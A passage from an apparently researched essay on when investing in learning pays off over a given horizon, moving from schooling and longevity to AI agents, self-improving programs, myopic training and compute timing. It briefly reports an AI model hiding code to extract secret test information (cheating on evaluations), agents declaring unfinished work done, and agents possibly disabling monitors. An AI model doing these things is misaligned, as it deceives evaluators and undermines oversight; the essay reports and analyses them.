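This avoids the main worry about the Huntington disease evidence, because the girls were healthy when they or their parents made the decision. Other episodes show the same pattern. Bleakley reports an elasticity of about 0.9 both for the fall in schooling as HIV spread through sub-Saharan Africa and for the rise in schooling when treatment reached Malawi. The elasticity is about 0.4 in a different sample of families with Huntington disease.

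An elasticity near 1 may sound large, but Bleakley shows that the extra schooling is worth little compared with the longer life itself. Suppose someone with ten years of schooling can expect a working life that is 10 per cent longer, and each year of schooling raises earnings by 10 per cent. Without any more schooling, they already earn about 10 per cent more over their lifetime, because they use what they know for longer. With an elasticity of 1, they would take one more year of school, and Bleakley's formula puts the additional gain at

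½ × 0.1² × 0.1 × 10 = 0.005,

or half a per cent of lifetime income. The gain is small for the same reason that a faint hint was nearly worthless to the shopkeeper. The old amount of schooling was the best one for the old horizon, and it is still close to the best one for the new horizon. Bleakley estimates that for the typical low-income country, moving to Japan's survival rates would bring a gain through this channel of less than 1 per cent of lifetime income.

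### Longer lives with fewer working hours

The economist Moshe Hazan raised the best-known objection to the theory in *Longevity and Lifetime Labor Supply* (2009). People earn a return on their skills only while they work, and living longer doesn't necessarily mean working more hours. American men born in 1970 could expect to live much longer than those born in 1840 but work fewer hours in total, because working weeks got shorter and retirement came earlier. Yet they spent far more years in school. Hazan argues that longer life can increase schooling by raising the return on skills only if it also increases lifetime hours of work, and that it therefore cannot explain the historical rise in schooling.

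Cervellati and Sunde (2013), in *Life Expectancy, Schooling, and Lifetime Labor Supply*, reply that total working hours are the wrong measure. A student weighs the wages lost by staying in school another year against higher wages later. If the working week becomes 20 per cent shorter at every age, the lost wages and the later gains both shrink by 20 per cent, so the best amount of schooling stays the same. If fewer people die between 25 and 50, students are more likely to receive the later wages, while the wages lost at 20 hardly change, so more schooling is worthwhile. The extra years in school then reduce total working hours further. Cervellati and Sunde find that the benefits of schooling rose relative to its costs for American men born between 1840 and 1930.

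This reply shows that Hazan's condition is not necessary, but it does not show that longer life was the main cause of the growth in education. In their working paper, Oster and colleagues estimate that longer life explains only about 2 per cent of the increase in American college completion between 1960 and 2010, and about 9 per cent of the average difference in enrolment between countries. Hazan's objection also concerns a trend over more than a century, during which wages, schools and jobs all changed. It does not undermine the Huntington and Sri Lankan results, because those compare people living at the same time.

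### Six choices left, or only one

Wilson, Geana and colleagues set people's horizons directly in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* (2014), using a game now known as the horizon task. A player sees two slot machines with different average payoffs, which the player doesn't know. The computer dictates the first four plays, which show the player either two results from each machine or three from one and one from the other. The player then gets either one free choice or six, and knows how many.

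Trying the less familiar machine can be an investment. Suppose one machine always gives 50 points, and the other is equally likely to always give 30 or always give 56. Trying the unknown machine loses seven points on average. Half the time it turns out to be six points better, so having tried it adds an average of three points to each later choice, and three later choices are enough to make up for the loss. A player with only one choice left should take the 50 points. With six left, trying the unknown machine first earns an average of 308 points, compared with 300 from always choosing the known one.

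Players' choices roughly matched this calculation. On their first free choice, they picked the less familiar machine more often when they had six choices than when they had one. Their choices also became more random, depending less on which machine had paid better so far. Wilson, Geana and colleagues interpret this randomness as a second way of exploring. Players may instead take less care over a single choice when five more will follow, but that would not explain why they picked the less familiar machine more often.

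The same people played both versions, so differences in health, family or ability cannot explain the result. The whole game lasts only seconds, so the effect of the number of uses can also be distinguished from the effect of time passing. Having five later choices was enough to change behaviour. But the players were learning a fact about a machine, which takes much less time and effort than learning a profession.

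### Do longer-lived animals have larger brains?

A brain uses a lot of energy and takes a long time to grow, and the animal then uses it for the rest of its life. If longer use justifies a larger investment, natural selection should tend to produce larger brains in species that live longer. A small example is the sea squirt, which loses most of its larval nervous system after settling on a rock.

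Across species, a longer life often goes with a larger investment in the brain. González-Lagos, Sol and Reader (2010), in *Large-Brained Mammals Live Longer*, compared 493 mammal species and found that those with large brains for their body size had longer lives and longer reproductive lives. Smeele, Conde and colleagues (2022) used zoo records of 133,818 parrots from 244 species and found that species with relatively large brains also lived longer.

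Researchers disagree about why animals with larger brains tend to live longer. A long life may make a large brain worth growing, but a large brain may also help an animal find food and avoid danger, and so live longer. Smeele, Conde and colleagues favour this second explanation for parrots. A third factor may also produce both large brains and long lives. Barton and Capellini found in *Maternal Investment, Life Histories, and the Costs of Brain Growth in Mammals* (2011) that mammals with larger brains have longer pregnancies and nurse their young for longer. After they controlled for this, brain size was no longer related to lifespan. They argue that large-brained mammals grow up slowly and live long because large brains take a long time to build.

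Breeding experiments can separate these possibilities better than comparisons between species, and they complicate all of them. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019), in *Large Brains, Short Life*, studied guppies from lines they had bred for large or small brains, which differed in relative brain size by about 12 per cent. In safe tanks, the large-brained fish had 22 per cent shorter lives. A large brain evidently has a biological drawback, which a wild animal might offset by escaping predators but a fish in a safe tank could not.

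The short-horizon argument is about how lifespan affects learning, the reverse of the effect shown in the guppies. Burger, Kolss and colleagues tested it in fruit flies in *Learning Ability and Longevity* (2008). Flies bred for better learning lived about 15 per cent less than ordinary flies. Flies bred for long life were also almost 40 per cent worse at learning when young, although the difference disappeared with age. This contradicts a simple rule that long life favours learning, but it fits the calculation based on how often learning is used. Nothing in the breeding programme for long life rewarded flies for learning, so the extra days added few occasions on which learning would have helped, while its biological burden stayed the same.

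Selection set how much flies and guppies invest in their brains, based on the average results of earlier generations, so a fly that will die tomorrow hatches with the same capacity to learn as its longer-lived sisters. The Huntington families and the slot-machine players, by contrast, changed their own plans when they learned how much time or how many choices they had left. A shorter horizon can therefore reduce what an individual chooses to invest, which the human evidence addresses, without changing the capacity built in by selection, which the animal evidence addresses.

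## When do AI systems recover the cost of learning something reusable?

Researchers can measure how much computation goes into improving an AI system, and how much the improvement saves or how much it raises performance at each later use. Break-even points calculated this way range from three uses to many thousands, and some improvements never break even.

### Thinking about a document before the questions arrive

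A language model that reasons from scratch on every query may interpret the same contract ten times if a user asks ten questions about it. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) had models study a text before the questions arrived, when they would otherwise be idle. The model draws inferences that look useful, rewrites the text to include them, and later answers questions from the rewritten version.

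To test this, Lin and colleagues split maths problems into a background and a question. In one competition problem, two players take turns removing one or four counters from a stack, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A model can work out from the rules alone that the first player loses if the stack size leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 5. The question is how many stack sizes up to 2,024 let the second player win, so a model that has already found this pattern only has to count.

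Models that prepared in this way reached the same accuracy with about a fifth as many *tokens* (the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes) at question time. The preparation uses tokens too, so Lin and colleagues also generated about ten extra questions for each background in a set of school-level problems. They priced each token used at question time at ten times the price of a preparation token, because computing is more expensive when a user is waiting. When ten questions shared a background, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5.

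These two ratios give a rough break-even point. Let an ordinary answer cost 1 and the preparation cost P. A prepared answer costs 0.2, so ten questions cost P + 2 in total. A 2.5-fold saving means that they cost 10/2.5 = 4, which makes P = 2. Each question saves 0.8, so the preparation breaks even at

2/0.8 = 2.5 questions,

or three in practice. If only one question ever comes, preparing for it more than doubles the cost, from 1 to 2.2.

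The fivefold and 2.5-fold figures come from different comparisons, but the break-even point depends little on the fivefold figure. Even if prepared answers cost nothing, P would be 4 and the break-even point would be four questions. The relative price of tokens matters much more. If tokens cost the same at all times, the preparation would cost as much as 20 ordinary answers, and recovering that cost would take 25 questions. Much of the benefit therefore comes from moving work to a time when computing is cheap.

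The preparation also has to cover what the user will ask. Lin and colleagues used another language model to score how likely each question was, given the background, and sorted the questions into five groups by score. The more predictable the questions were, the more the preparation improved accuracy. In the break-even formula, an unpredictable question has low relevance. If the preparation helped with only half the questions, the break-even point would double to five.

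Savings were smaller in a more realistic test, where an agent explored a software project before receiving a request for a new feature. Preparation reduced the tokens needed after the request arrived by a factor of about 1.5 at best. If preparation again used as many tokens as two ordinary answers, it would take six requests at that rate to make up for it.

Other kinds of preprocessing can also be spread over many uses. *Rethinking Retrieval in the Long-Context Era* (2026) describes a method that organizes each document into a tree so that the model can read less of it when answering a question. In one collection, 887 questions share 64 documents, or about 14 questions per document, and building the trees takes 2,209 input tokens per question. With one question per document, it would take about 30,600.

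The break-even point also depends on how good the alternative is. *H-BRICK* (2026) measures it for an index of routes on a grid map, compared with running an ordinary search for each query. In one set of conditions, the index breaks even after between 46 and 392 queries, depending on the map. Where the flow of routes is sparser, the index breaks even only after 57,581 queries on one map and never does on another, because looking up a route in the index there is no faster than searching for it.

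### When stored knowledge slows a system down

Preparation can make answers worse. When Lin and colleagues allowed the most computation at question time, models without preparation did slightly better on the school-level problems. They suggest this is probably because the prepared text contained distracting material unrelated to the question.

AI researchers met a more serious form of this difficulty in the 1980s. PRODIGY, a program that solved planning problems by searching through possible actions, learned rules from experience to guide later searches. One kind rejected choices that were bound to fail. But before using a rule, the program had to check whether it fitted the situation, which took time even when it didn't. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987) concluded in *Acquiring effective search control rules* that applying such knowledge has to save more time in total than the program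 spends testing whether it applies. This became known as the *utility problem*.

Suppose a rule takes time m to check, applies to a fraction p of decisions, and saves time s whenever it applies. On average, it saves ps − m per decision. A rule that saves 50 milliseconds on one decision in a hundred, but takes one millisecond to check every time, loses an average of half a millisecond per decision. The total loss grows with each use, so an agent that will make many decisions has more reason to avoid such a rule than one that will make few.

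Minton's remedy was to have PRODIGY estimate, while it worked, how much time each rule saved and how much it used, and discard any rule that used more than it saved. According to Zito-Wolf (1991), in *Book Review*, the program typically kept about 20 per cent of the rules it generated. With those rules, it solved problems two to three times faster in three domains, nearly as fast as with handwritten rules.

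In the extreme case, checking a single learned rule can take so much work that a program gets slower as it learns. *The Problem of Expensive Chunks* examines this problem in Soar, another problem-solving program, whose learned rules are called chunks. Minton also showed that the utility problem has no general solution, though *A Formal Framework for Speedup Learning from Problems and Solutions* proposes avoiding it in some cases by letting a system learn only forms of knowledge that are efficient to use.

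Doorenbos, Tambe and Newell (1992) found a counterexample to many researchers' conclusion that a system could not simply keep adding rules. Their version of Soar worked out how to get messages to the right people in a 61-person organization, and over 200 problems it added 10,112 rules to its original 1,819. The effort of matching rules to situations did not increase, and several hypotheses failed to explain why. Total time per decision started at 1.28 seconds and rose by about 0.47 seconds for every 10,000 rules added. After 10,000 additions, the program therefore had to solve a problem in about 27 per cent fewer decisions to save any time. The number of decisions per problem fell sharply at first and then more slowly, and almost all the later problems were short.

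Rules from the early problems were the most useful. One rule the program learned on the first problem handled a certain subtask every time it came up again. But frequent use doesn't guarantee a net gain. *Direct cognition problem* (2026) applies Minton's test to a system that accumulates mathematical results and can keep only a limited number active. It therefore measures how often a learned fragment recurs separately from whether having it available leads to more new results per unit of computation.

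### Agents that write their own tools and notes

Current AI agents can store what they learn without changing the model's weights. They write *persistent artifacts*, which are tools, notes or skill files that later runs can use. *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much different language models gain from these artifacts and at what cost.

In Singh and colleagues' main chess test, each model starts with an empty folder and plays 16 training games against the chess program Stockfish. Each game begins in a fresh session, so only the folder carries over from earlier games. The model then reviews the games, with a rating of each of its moves from a much stronger setting of Stockfish, and revises its programs and notes. There are 20 such rounds. Between rounds, the researchers score the model on 12 games against opponents from the training range and 12 against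 a stronger one. The model doesn't get to review these games. The score is the percentage of games won, with a draw counting as half a win.

Some models improved a lot. Claude Fable 5's score against opponents from the training range rose from 37.5 to an average of 73.3 in the last five rounds, and Claude Opus 5's rose from 25.0 to 66.4. GPT-5.6 Sol's went from near zero to 36.9. The researchers also ran the experiment with Go and Hex on small boards. In Hex, players try to connect opposite sides of the board. Fable 5 went from 20 to 80 in Go, and Sol went from 40 to 77.5 in Hex.

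Singh and colleagues then divided each model's gain by the dollar cost of playing and reviewing its training games. They measured both up to the point where the model had made about 90 per cent of its estimated total improvement. Averaged over chess, Go and Hex, Sol gained 298 points per $1,000 and Opus 4.8 gained 14.

A ten-point gain means one extra win in every ten games. If each extra win is worth $1, the gain per game is ten cents, and the break-even points are as follows.

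| Model | Points gained per $1,000 | Cost of a ten-point gain | Games to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 298 | $34 | about 340 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 233 | $43 | about 430 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57 | $175 | about 1,750 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | $714 | about 7,100 |

If each extra win is worth $100, Sol would need four games to recover the cost of learning, and Opus 4.8 would need 72. The same ten-point improvement can therefore be a good investment for one model and a poor one for another, even if both will play the same number of games. Ranking the models by cost also gives a different order from ranking them by final performance. Fable 5 ended up the strongest player, although each point cost about five times as much as it did for Sol.

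These figures are averages, so they don't show how much one more point would cost. Once a model has stopped improving, further rounds add to the cost without raising its score. The figures also depend on what each company charges for its model, and they leave out any effect of the artifacts on the cost of playing later games. They may overstate the investment for a model that had to play the training games anyway, since it would need to recover only the cost of the reviews.

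### When saved tools don't help

Several models gained nothing or got worse. GPT-5.6 Luna showed no reliable improvement across the three board games. It kept running out of its 64 model calls per game, so it eventually wrote itself a note to play the first legal move listed without comparing the options. In one chess game, this gave away a knight on the third move and allowed checkmate soon after the thirteenth. Improvements can also disappear suddenly. Opus 5 did well in Go until the last round, when a mistake in building a tool sharply lowered its score.

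Success in one game did not reliably predict success in another. Sol, the most efficient learner on the board games, declined in NetHack, a long dungeon-exploration game, from an average of about 570 points to about 420. Only Claude Opus 5.5 clearly improved at NetHack, from about 2,000 points to about 6,000. By the eleventh round, it had spent $1,073 on learning for an estimated gain of about 4,200 points per game. If 1,000 points were worth $1, it would need about 260 more games to recover the money. However, each model had only one run, and the games changed from round to round, so part of the variation reflects how hard they were.

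Gains were generally smaller or less consistent against stronger opponents than against those from the training range. In Go, Fable 5 gained 60 points against opponents from the training range and 50 against the stronger one. In Hex, however, Sol gained more against the stronger opponent. When transfer is weak, the learning helps less in games against unfamiliar opponents, so each of those games counts as less than a full use in deciding whether to invest.

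An agent also has to use a tool to recover the investment in building it. Singh and colleagues had another language model judge from the chess games and logs whether the player used a relevant artifact at each move. Luna didn't use its artifacts on about 98 per cent of the moves where one was relevant, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on about 87 per cent. For Fable 5, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Sol, the figure was between 2 and 6 per cent. GPT-5.5 used its artifacts at nearly every relevant move from the second round to the eighth, then at no more than half of them, although the artifacts hadn't changed. An agent that uses its tool on only one in 50 relevant moves needs 50 times as many moves to recover the investment as one that uses it every time.

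PRODIGY lost time by checking too many rules, whereas these agents often do worse because they don't check at all. But frequent use doesn't guarantee better results either. In Go, the share of relevant moves on which Opus 4.8 used its artifacts successfully rose from about 60 to 93 per cent, while its score fell from 40 to between 10 and 25. GPT-5.5 kept adding rules against an early pawn capture that repeatedly lost it material, but it continued to make the capture because its program looked up a list of prepared opening moves before checking the rules.

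How often stored work helps an agent depends on what the agent stored. Sol wrote a chess engine in its first round of revisions, and in one later game the engine chose every move and won. Sol also kept a list of bad moves in particular positions. One entry stopped Sol from repeating a losing queen move two rounds later, but that entry helps only if exactly the same position recurs. Storing more code does not necessarily lead to better results. After ten rounds of NetHack, Opus 5 had written three times as much tool code as Opus 5.5 but scored about a fifth as much.

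The experiment doesn't separate what the models learned by playing from what they could have worked out by thinking for just as long instead. It also doesn't test whether a model would choose to invest in reviewing its games, since the researchers made every model do so after each round.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

If an agent improves its method for making improvements, and not just its chess engine, the benefit could extend to tasks it has never seen. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with programs made of two parts. A *task agent* does the work, and a *meta agent* edits the code of both parts, including its own. The language model behind them stays fixed. In each round, the system picks an earlier version from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. That version writes a modified copy of itself, which goes into the archive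 after testing.

One 100-round experiment gave agents two tasks at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing *reward functions*, the scoring rules used to train a simulated four-legged robot. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a run takes about 83.6 million tokens, of which 33 million are for rewriting code and 50.6 million are for testing which changes help. Judging a paper takes about 5,000 tokens, so a run uses about as many tokens as judging 17,000 papers.

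Accuracy at judging papers rose from 0 to 71 per cent, and the robot score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. The first gain looks larger than it is because the original program scored zero only for not giving its answers in the required format, which a programmer could easily have fixed. A reviewing program that other researchers designed by hand gets 63 per cent. The gain over that program is 8 correct decisions per 100 papers instead of 71, or about 105,000 tokens per extra correct decision if the agent goes on to judge 10,000 papers. Even this gain is uncertain, because the confidence interval for the new agents runs from 59 to 75 per cent, which includes 63. The robot score is also only slightly above the 0.348 from a simple reward function that people wrote.

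Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the gains transferred to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad maths problems. They gave meta agents from the earlier runs 50 rounds to produce programs for this task, without letting the meta agents change themselves. The programs reached a median accuracy of 63 per cent, while those from the original meta agent stayed at zero. Moving only the meta agent to the new task gave 62 per cent, and moving only the task agent gave 10 per cent. What the agents had learned about judging papers and training robots was of little use for grading maths. But the meta agents had also acquired a memory of earlier attempts and a record of which changes had raised the scores, and these help with any task that allows repeated attempts.

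When Zhang and colleagues let the meta agents keep rewriting themselves on the grading task for 200 rounds, the experienced ones reached 64 per cent and those starting from scratch reached 61 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The earlier investment therefore seems to have mostly saved time. It would be worth much more to someone who needed a working grader within 50 rounds than to someone who could wait for 200.

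## Can an agent that cares about only one episode gain by improving itself?

The short-horizon argument is most convincing for an agent that values only its next reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) calls the training of such agents *myopic reinforcement learning*. Suppose one of these agents earns a reward for each item it finishes in a repetitive chore. It will do the next item instead of writing a script to automate the chore, because writing the script earns nothing at that step, however much time it would save later.

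Leike and colleagues saw a possible safety advantage in this. An agent might go against its user's wishes by, for example, disabling the systems that monitor it or creating other agents to help it. Such actions might take several steps to benefit the agent, so a myopic agent may be less prone to them. Investing in better thinking also usually brings a loss now and a gain later.

The disadvantage of myopic training is worse performance. The user has to do the *credit assignment*, which means deciding which earlier actions to reinforce for a later reward, and has to reward each useful action as it happens. Leike and colleagues point out that a user could teach an agent a backflip this way without being able to do one. But the agent has less room for ingenuity, and the user becomes responsible for avoiding long-term harm.

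A myopic agent may therefore still improve itself if the user rewards it for doing so. COACH, one of the algorithms that Leike and colleagues describe, learns from feedback about an action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than what the agent would usually do, including later consequences. A user who knows that a script will save hours can reward the agent for writing it, so the agent doesn't need to look ahead. But if the user hasn't thought of a script, the agent will keep doing the task by hand.

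The argument also depends on what counts as a step. If a step is one complete answer from a language model, the model can work out a pattern at the start of the answer and use it in the rest, before the reward arrives.

### Two hundred steps and one script

Now let the agent care about everything up to the end of its task. The task has 200 similar steps of three minutes each, or ten hours of work. A script would take 40 minutes to write and save two minutes on each remaining step. If the agent has already done k steps by hand, writing the script saves

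2(200 − k) − 40 = 360 − 2k minutes.

At the start, the saving is six hours, so the task takes four hours instead of ten. Each step the agent does by hand before writing the script reduces the saving by two minutes. Writing the script just before step 180, with 21 steps left, saves two minutes. Writing it just after step 180 breaks even, and writing it any later wastes time. Doing the first five steps by hand reduces the saving by only ten minutes, and the agent may learn something that makes the script better.

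A task of 15 steps is too short to make this script worth writing. The script could save at most 30 minutes, and writing it would increase the total work from 45 minutes to 55.

Heavy discounting can rule out the script even on the 200-step task. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, the agent values all the later savings at less than 38 minutes.

This assumes the agent's reward depends on time. If it gets the same reward for finishing in ten hours as in four, saving six hours gains it nothing. But with a limit of five hours, it would finish only 100 steps by hand, while with the script it would finish all 200 with an hour to spare. In general, an agent with T minutes left and more steps than it can finish can do T/3 of them by hand, or T − 40 if it writes the script first. It finishes more steps with the script if T is more than 60. Even an agent that looked only 90 minutes ahead would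 write the script, because it would finish 50 steps in that time instead of 30.

### Cheap improvements and important steps

A script is still worth writing for the 15-step task if it takes less than 30 minutes, and AI agents often write code quickly. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The break-even point falls if the speedup is greater for writing code than for the chore. An equal speedup on both leaves it unchanged, because the writing time and the time saved shrink by the same factor. If the script takes ten minutes to write and still saves two minutes per step, it breaks even after five steps and saves a net 20 minutes on the 15-step task.

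An improvement can also be worth making if the agent uses it only once, on an important step. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the finished work contains an error that would lose the whole reward, and the agent could write a test that catches two thirds of such errors. Running the test once raises the chance of success from 70 to 90 per cent. If the reward is worth 300 minutes of the agent's time, the test is worth 60 minutes, so it is worth writing if that takes 40 minutes.

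### Copies working at the same time

Ten copies of the agent could split the 200 steps and finish by hand in an hour. If each copy wrote its own script, each would spend 40 minutes to save 40. But if one copy writes the script while the other nine work by hand, the nine finish 120 steps in those 40 minutes. All ten then use the script to finish the last 80 steps in eight minutes, and the task takes 48 minutes instead of 60.

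Copies make a larger difference when there is more work than they can finish. With an hour left, a single agent does 20 steps whether or not it writes the script. Ten copies do 200 steps by hand, or 320 if one of them writes the script for all. This extra output gives a copy a reason to write the script only if it cares about what the whole group achieves in the episode. Whether it has a reason to help copies in later episodes is a separate question.

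Writing the script is harder to split among copies. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, an essay by a METR researcher, describes a typical one-hour task, such as debugging, as nearly impossible to subdivide. If the script takes 40 minutes however many copies work on it, an agent that cares about only the next half hour gains nothing from it.

### How long is one task for a current agent?

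METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it, and estimates the length at which each model succeeds half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates for models up to February 2026, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

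The table divides each of these lengths into three-minute steps and shows how many minutes the 40-minute script would save.

| Model | Task length in human time | Three-minute steps | Minutes saved if the script fits every step | Minutes saved if it fits one step in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 1 | −38 | −40 |
| o1 | 40 minutes | 13 | −14 | −37 |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours | 60 | 80 | −28 |
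| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 240 | 440 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 40 hours | 800 | 1,560 | 120 |

The last column is closer to the tasks METR has in mind. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could work on them at once. By the same standard, the 200-step chore is a three-minute task done 200 times. METR's typical long task is like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. A script written for one fix may be useless for the next, but a tool that records what the system is doing could help with many.

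The estimates for long tasks are also imprecise. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. If the script fits one step in ten, it wastes 20 minutes at 5 hours and saves almost four hours at 66. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier test suite were designed to take 16 hours or more. The November update added longer tasks.

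Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such estimates greatly overstate what agents can do in real research, because data from inside OpenAI and Google shows much shorter task lengths. If the true figure were three hours, a script would still be worthwhile if it fit every step, but not if it fit only a tenth of them.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 human minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is therefore a much bigger advance than going from 3 minutes to 30, though both are tenfold increases. In this harder range, the script begins to save more work than it takes to write.

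An agent that cares about only one episode has a horizon as long as the episode its developer gives it, even if it is able to finish a week-long task. But because agents usually work faster than people, even a short episode can contain hundreds of chances to use an improvement.

### Agents that improve their work during a task

*AREX-2* (AREX Team, 2026) describes an agent trained to keep improving a solution within one task. In each round, the agent submits a solution, sees the score and any error reports, and decides what to change. To produce training examples, the team had another agent work on machine-learning and programming problems for hours at a time, with hundreds of tool calls per problem.

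The team told this agent how many rounds and how much time it had, so it could use early rounds to measure and later ones to make changes based on those measurements, instead of submitting its best guess immediately. It also read documentation, looked up papers and ran small experiments to learn how its working environment behaved. It then applied these findings in later rounds of the same task, so both the investment and the return fell within one episode.

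The trained agent earned a medal in 81.8 per cent of attempts on a set of machine-learning competitions, with up to 12 hours for each and some prepared guidance documents. GPT-5.6 Sol earned one in 72.7 per cent. Some of this improvement comes from revising the solution, which is like spending ten more minutes on a chess move. Only what the agent learns about its environment and can reuse is cognitive investment. The result also doesn't show that the agent cares about later rounds, because it learned to work this way by imitating examples.

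More time helps only while the rounds remain productive. The AREX paper approximates the total improvement as the average gain per productive round multiplied by the number of productive rounds. If 15 rounds add two points each and the rest add almost nothing, the agent gains about 30 points whether it has 15 rounds or 100.

Agents also make unwanted investments of this kind. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in some of its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests, which could help its later submissions in the same task. METR called this cheating. It estimated the model's task length at about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, but considered neither figure robust. Leike and colleagues hoped that myopic agents would be less prone to this sort of cheating. An agent that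 values only its next reward might be less prone to it, but an agent that values the whole episode can benefit from it.

### What fits inside an episode?

Notes are among the improvements that take the least effort, and an agent can use them many times during a long task. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, describe how long-running agents lose track of earlier decisions or declare a half-finished job done. A model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around it, called the *harness*, may summarize or discard earlier steps. A note from step 10 can then prevent a mistake at step 150. The harness can also run sub-agents, so an agent can hand over part of a task without building a helper from scratch. Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness.

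An agent that cares about only one episode can gain from writing scripts and tests if the task is long enough or the stakes are high enough. It can also gain from renting extra computing power. Buying a processor for one task would seldom be worthwhile, but renting one has hardly any initial cost to spread over later uses, so a single calculation can justify it. Free software libraries have a similar advantage because someone else has already written them.

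New training methods are much harder to fit into one episode. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's study of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible. They have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that each further 1 per cent reduction takes about 16 hours of human work. One per cent of two minutes is just over a second, so saving 16 hours would take about 48,000 training runs.

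METR also let six AI models work on the speedrun, spending up to $10,000 per run. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, achieved a speedup of about 1.5 per cent. If that took the full $10,000, the speedup would have to be applied to about $670,000 worth of training to pay for itself. Few single tasks involve that much. But the models started from a version that people had already optimized heavily, and early improvements to an untuned program can be far cheaper. *AREX-2* relies on such programs, since its team kept only problems with plenty of room for improvement.

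Even a valuable training method would usually come too late to help the agent that discovered it, because the agent's weights would stay the same until someone trained a new model. A new chip would take even longer, since a manufacturer would have to design and produce it.

An agent must also be able to tell whether an improvement works. It can run a script and check the output within minutes, but the value of a new research direction may not be clear until long after the episode ends. Current models are weaker at this kind of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

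The short-horizon argument therefore fails for many agents that care about only one episode. A long task leaves room for enough uses to justify an improvement, and notes that take little effort or tests before an important step can be worthwhile without many uses. The argument is still right that the agent gives no weight to uses beyond its horizon. It has no reason of its own to write the script with ten steps left, even if a thousand later agents could use it. For an agent that values only its next reward, the whole argument holds unless the user rewards the investment directly, and the agent spends ten hours on work it could have finished in four.

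## Why might an agent with plenty of time still decline to invest?

An agent that cares about the next fifty years can count nearly every later use of an improvement toward its payoff, so it should have little trouble recovering the investment. It may still decline because it has time to wait until the same improvement takes less effort, or until someone else makes it. It also has more to lose over a long future if the improvement might change its goals.

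### Waiting for a faster computer

A scientist has a fixed budget and a calculation that would run for years. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), worked out when to buy the computer. They assumed that the speed a given budget can buy doubles every 18 months, a common version of Moore's law. If the calculation takes T months on today's machine, it takes T·2^(−w/18) months on a machine bought w months from now. Someone who waits that long finishes after

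F(w) = w + T·2^(−w/18) months.

Waiting helps if F falls as w rises from zero. Its rate of change is

F′(w) = 1 − T(ln 2/18)·2^(−w/18),

which is negative at w = 0 only if T is greater than 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. Anyone with a shorter job should start now. For a longer job, setting F′ to zero gives the best wait, which is 26·ln(T/26) months. The best time to start a 41-month job is a year from now. It then takes 26 months and finishes about three months earlier than if the scientist had started at once.

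The same threshold applies to an agent that wants to get as much computing done as possible by a deadline. If the deadline is less than 26 months away, it should buy now. A longer horizon gives it a reason to wait. With five years to go, it should wait 34 months, which will let it get about 60 per cent more done than if it had bought immediately.

The result assumes that progress is steady and that a job stays on the machine where it began. *Simulations* (2012), which uses the same formula, warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) applied the argument to training AI models and concluded that runs of more than 14 or 15 months would lose to runs that started later. A reader commenting on that paper asked whether companies would simply move a partly trained model to new hardware.

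In a later estimate, the research group Epoch AI accepts that developers can add new chips during a run, but those developers still give up the chance to buy better ones later. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold. Together these make training about four times as efficient each year, which shortens the 26 months to 12/ln 4.05, or 8.6 months.

### How long does an improvement stay ahead?

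The cost of using AI has fallen even faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If an agent halves its own cost, general progress therefore catches up after

12 × ln 2/ln 13 ≈ 3.2 months.

Suppose an agent's work costs $100 a month. If nothing else changed, halving the cost would save $50 a month for as long as the work lasted. But if newer options keep getting cheaper and the agent can always switch to the cheapest one, the improvement's advantage shrinks to nothing in about three months. The total saving is then about $72, whether the agent cares about the next year or the next century. If the improvement also halves the cost of every newer option, the total rises to about $234, which is less than five months' savings at $50 a month. An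 agent that takes on more work as the work gets cheaper would save more.

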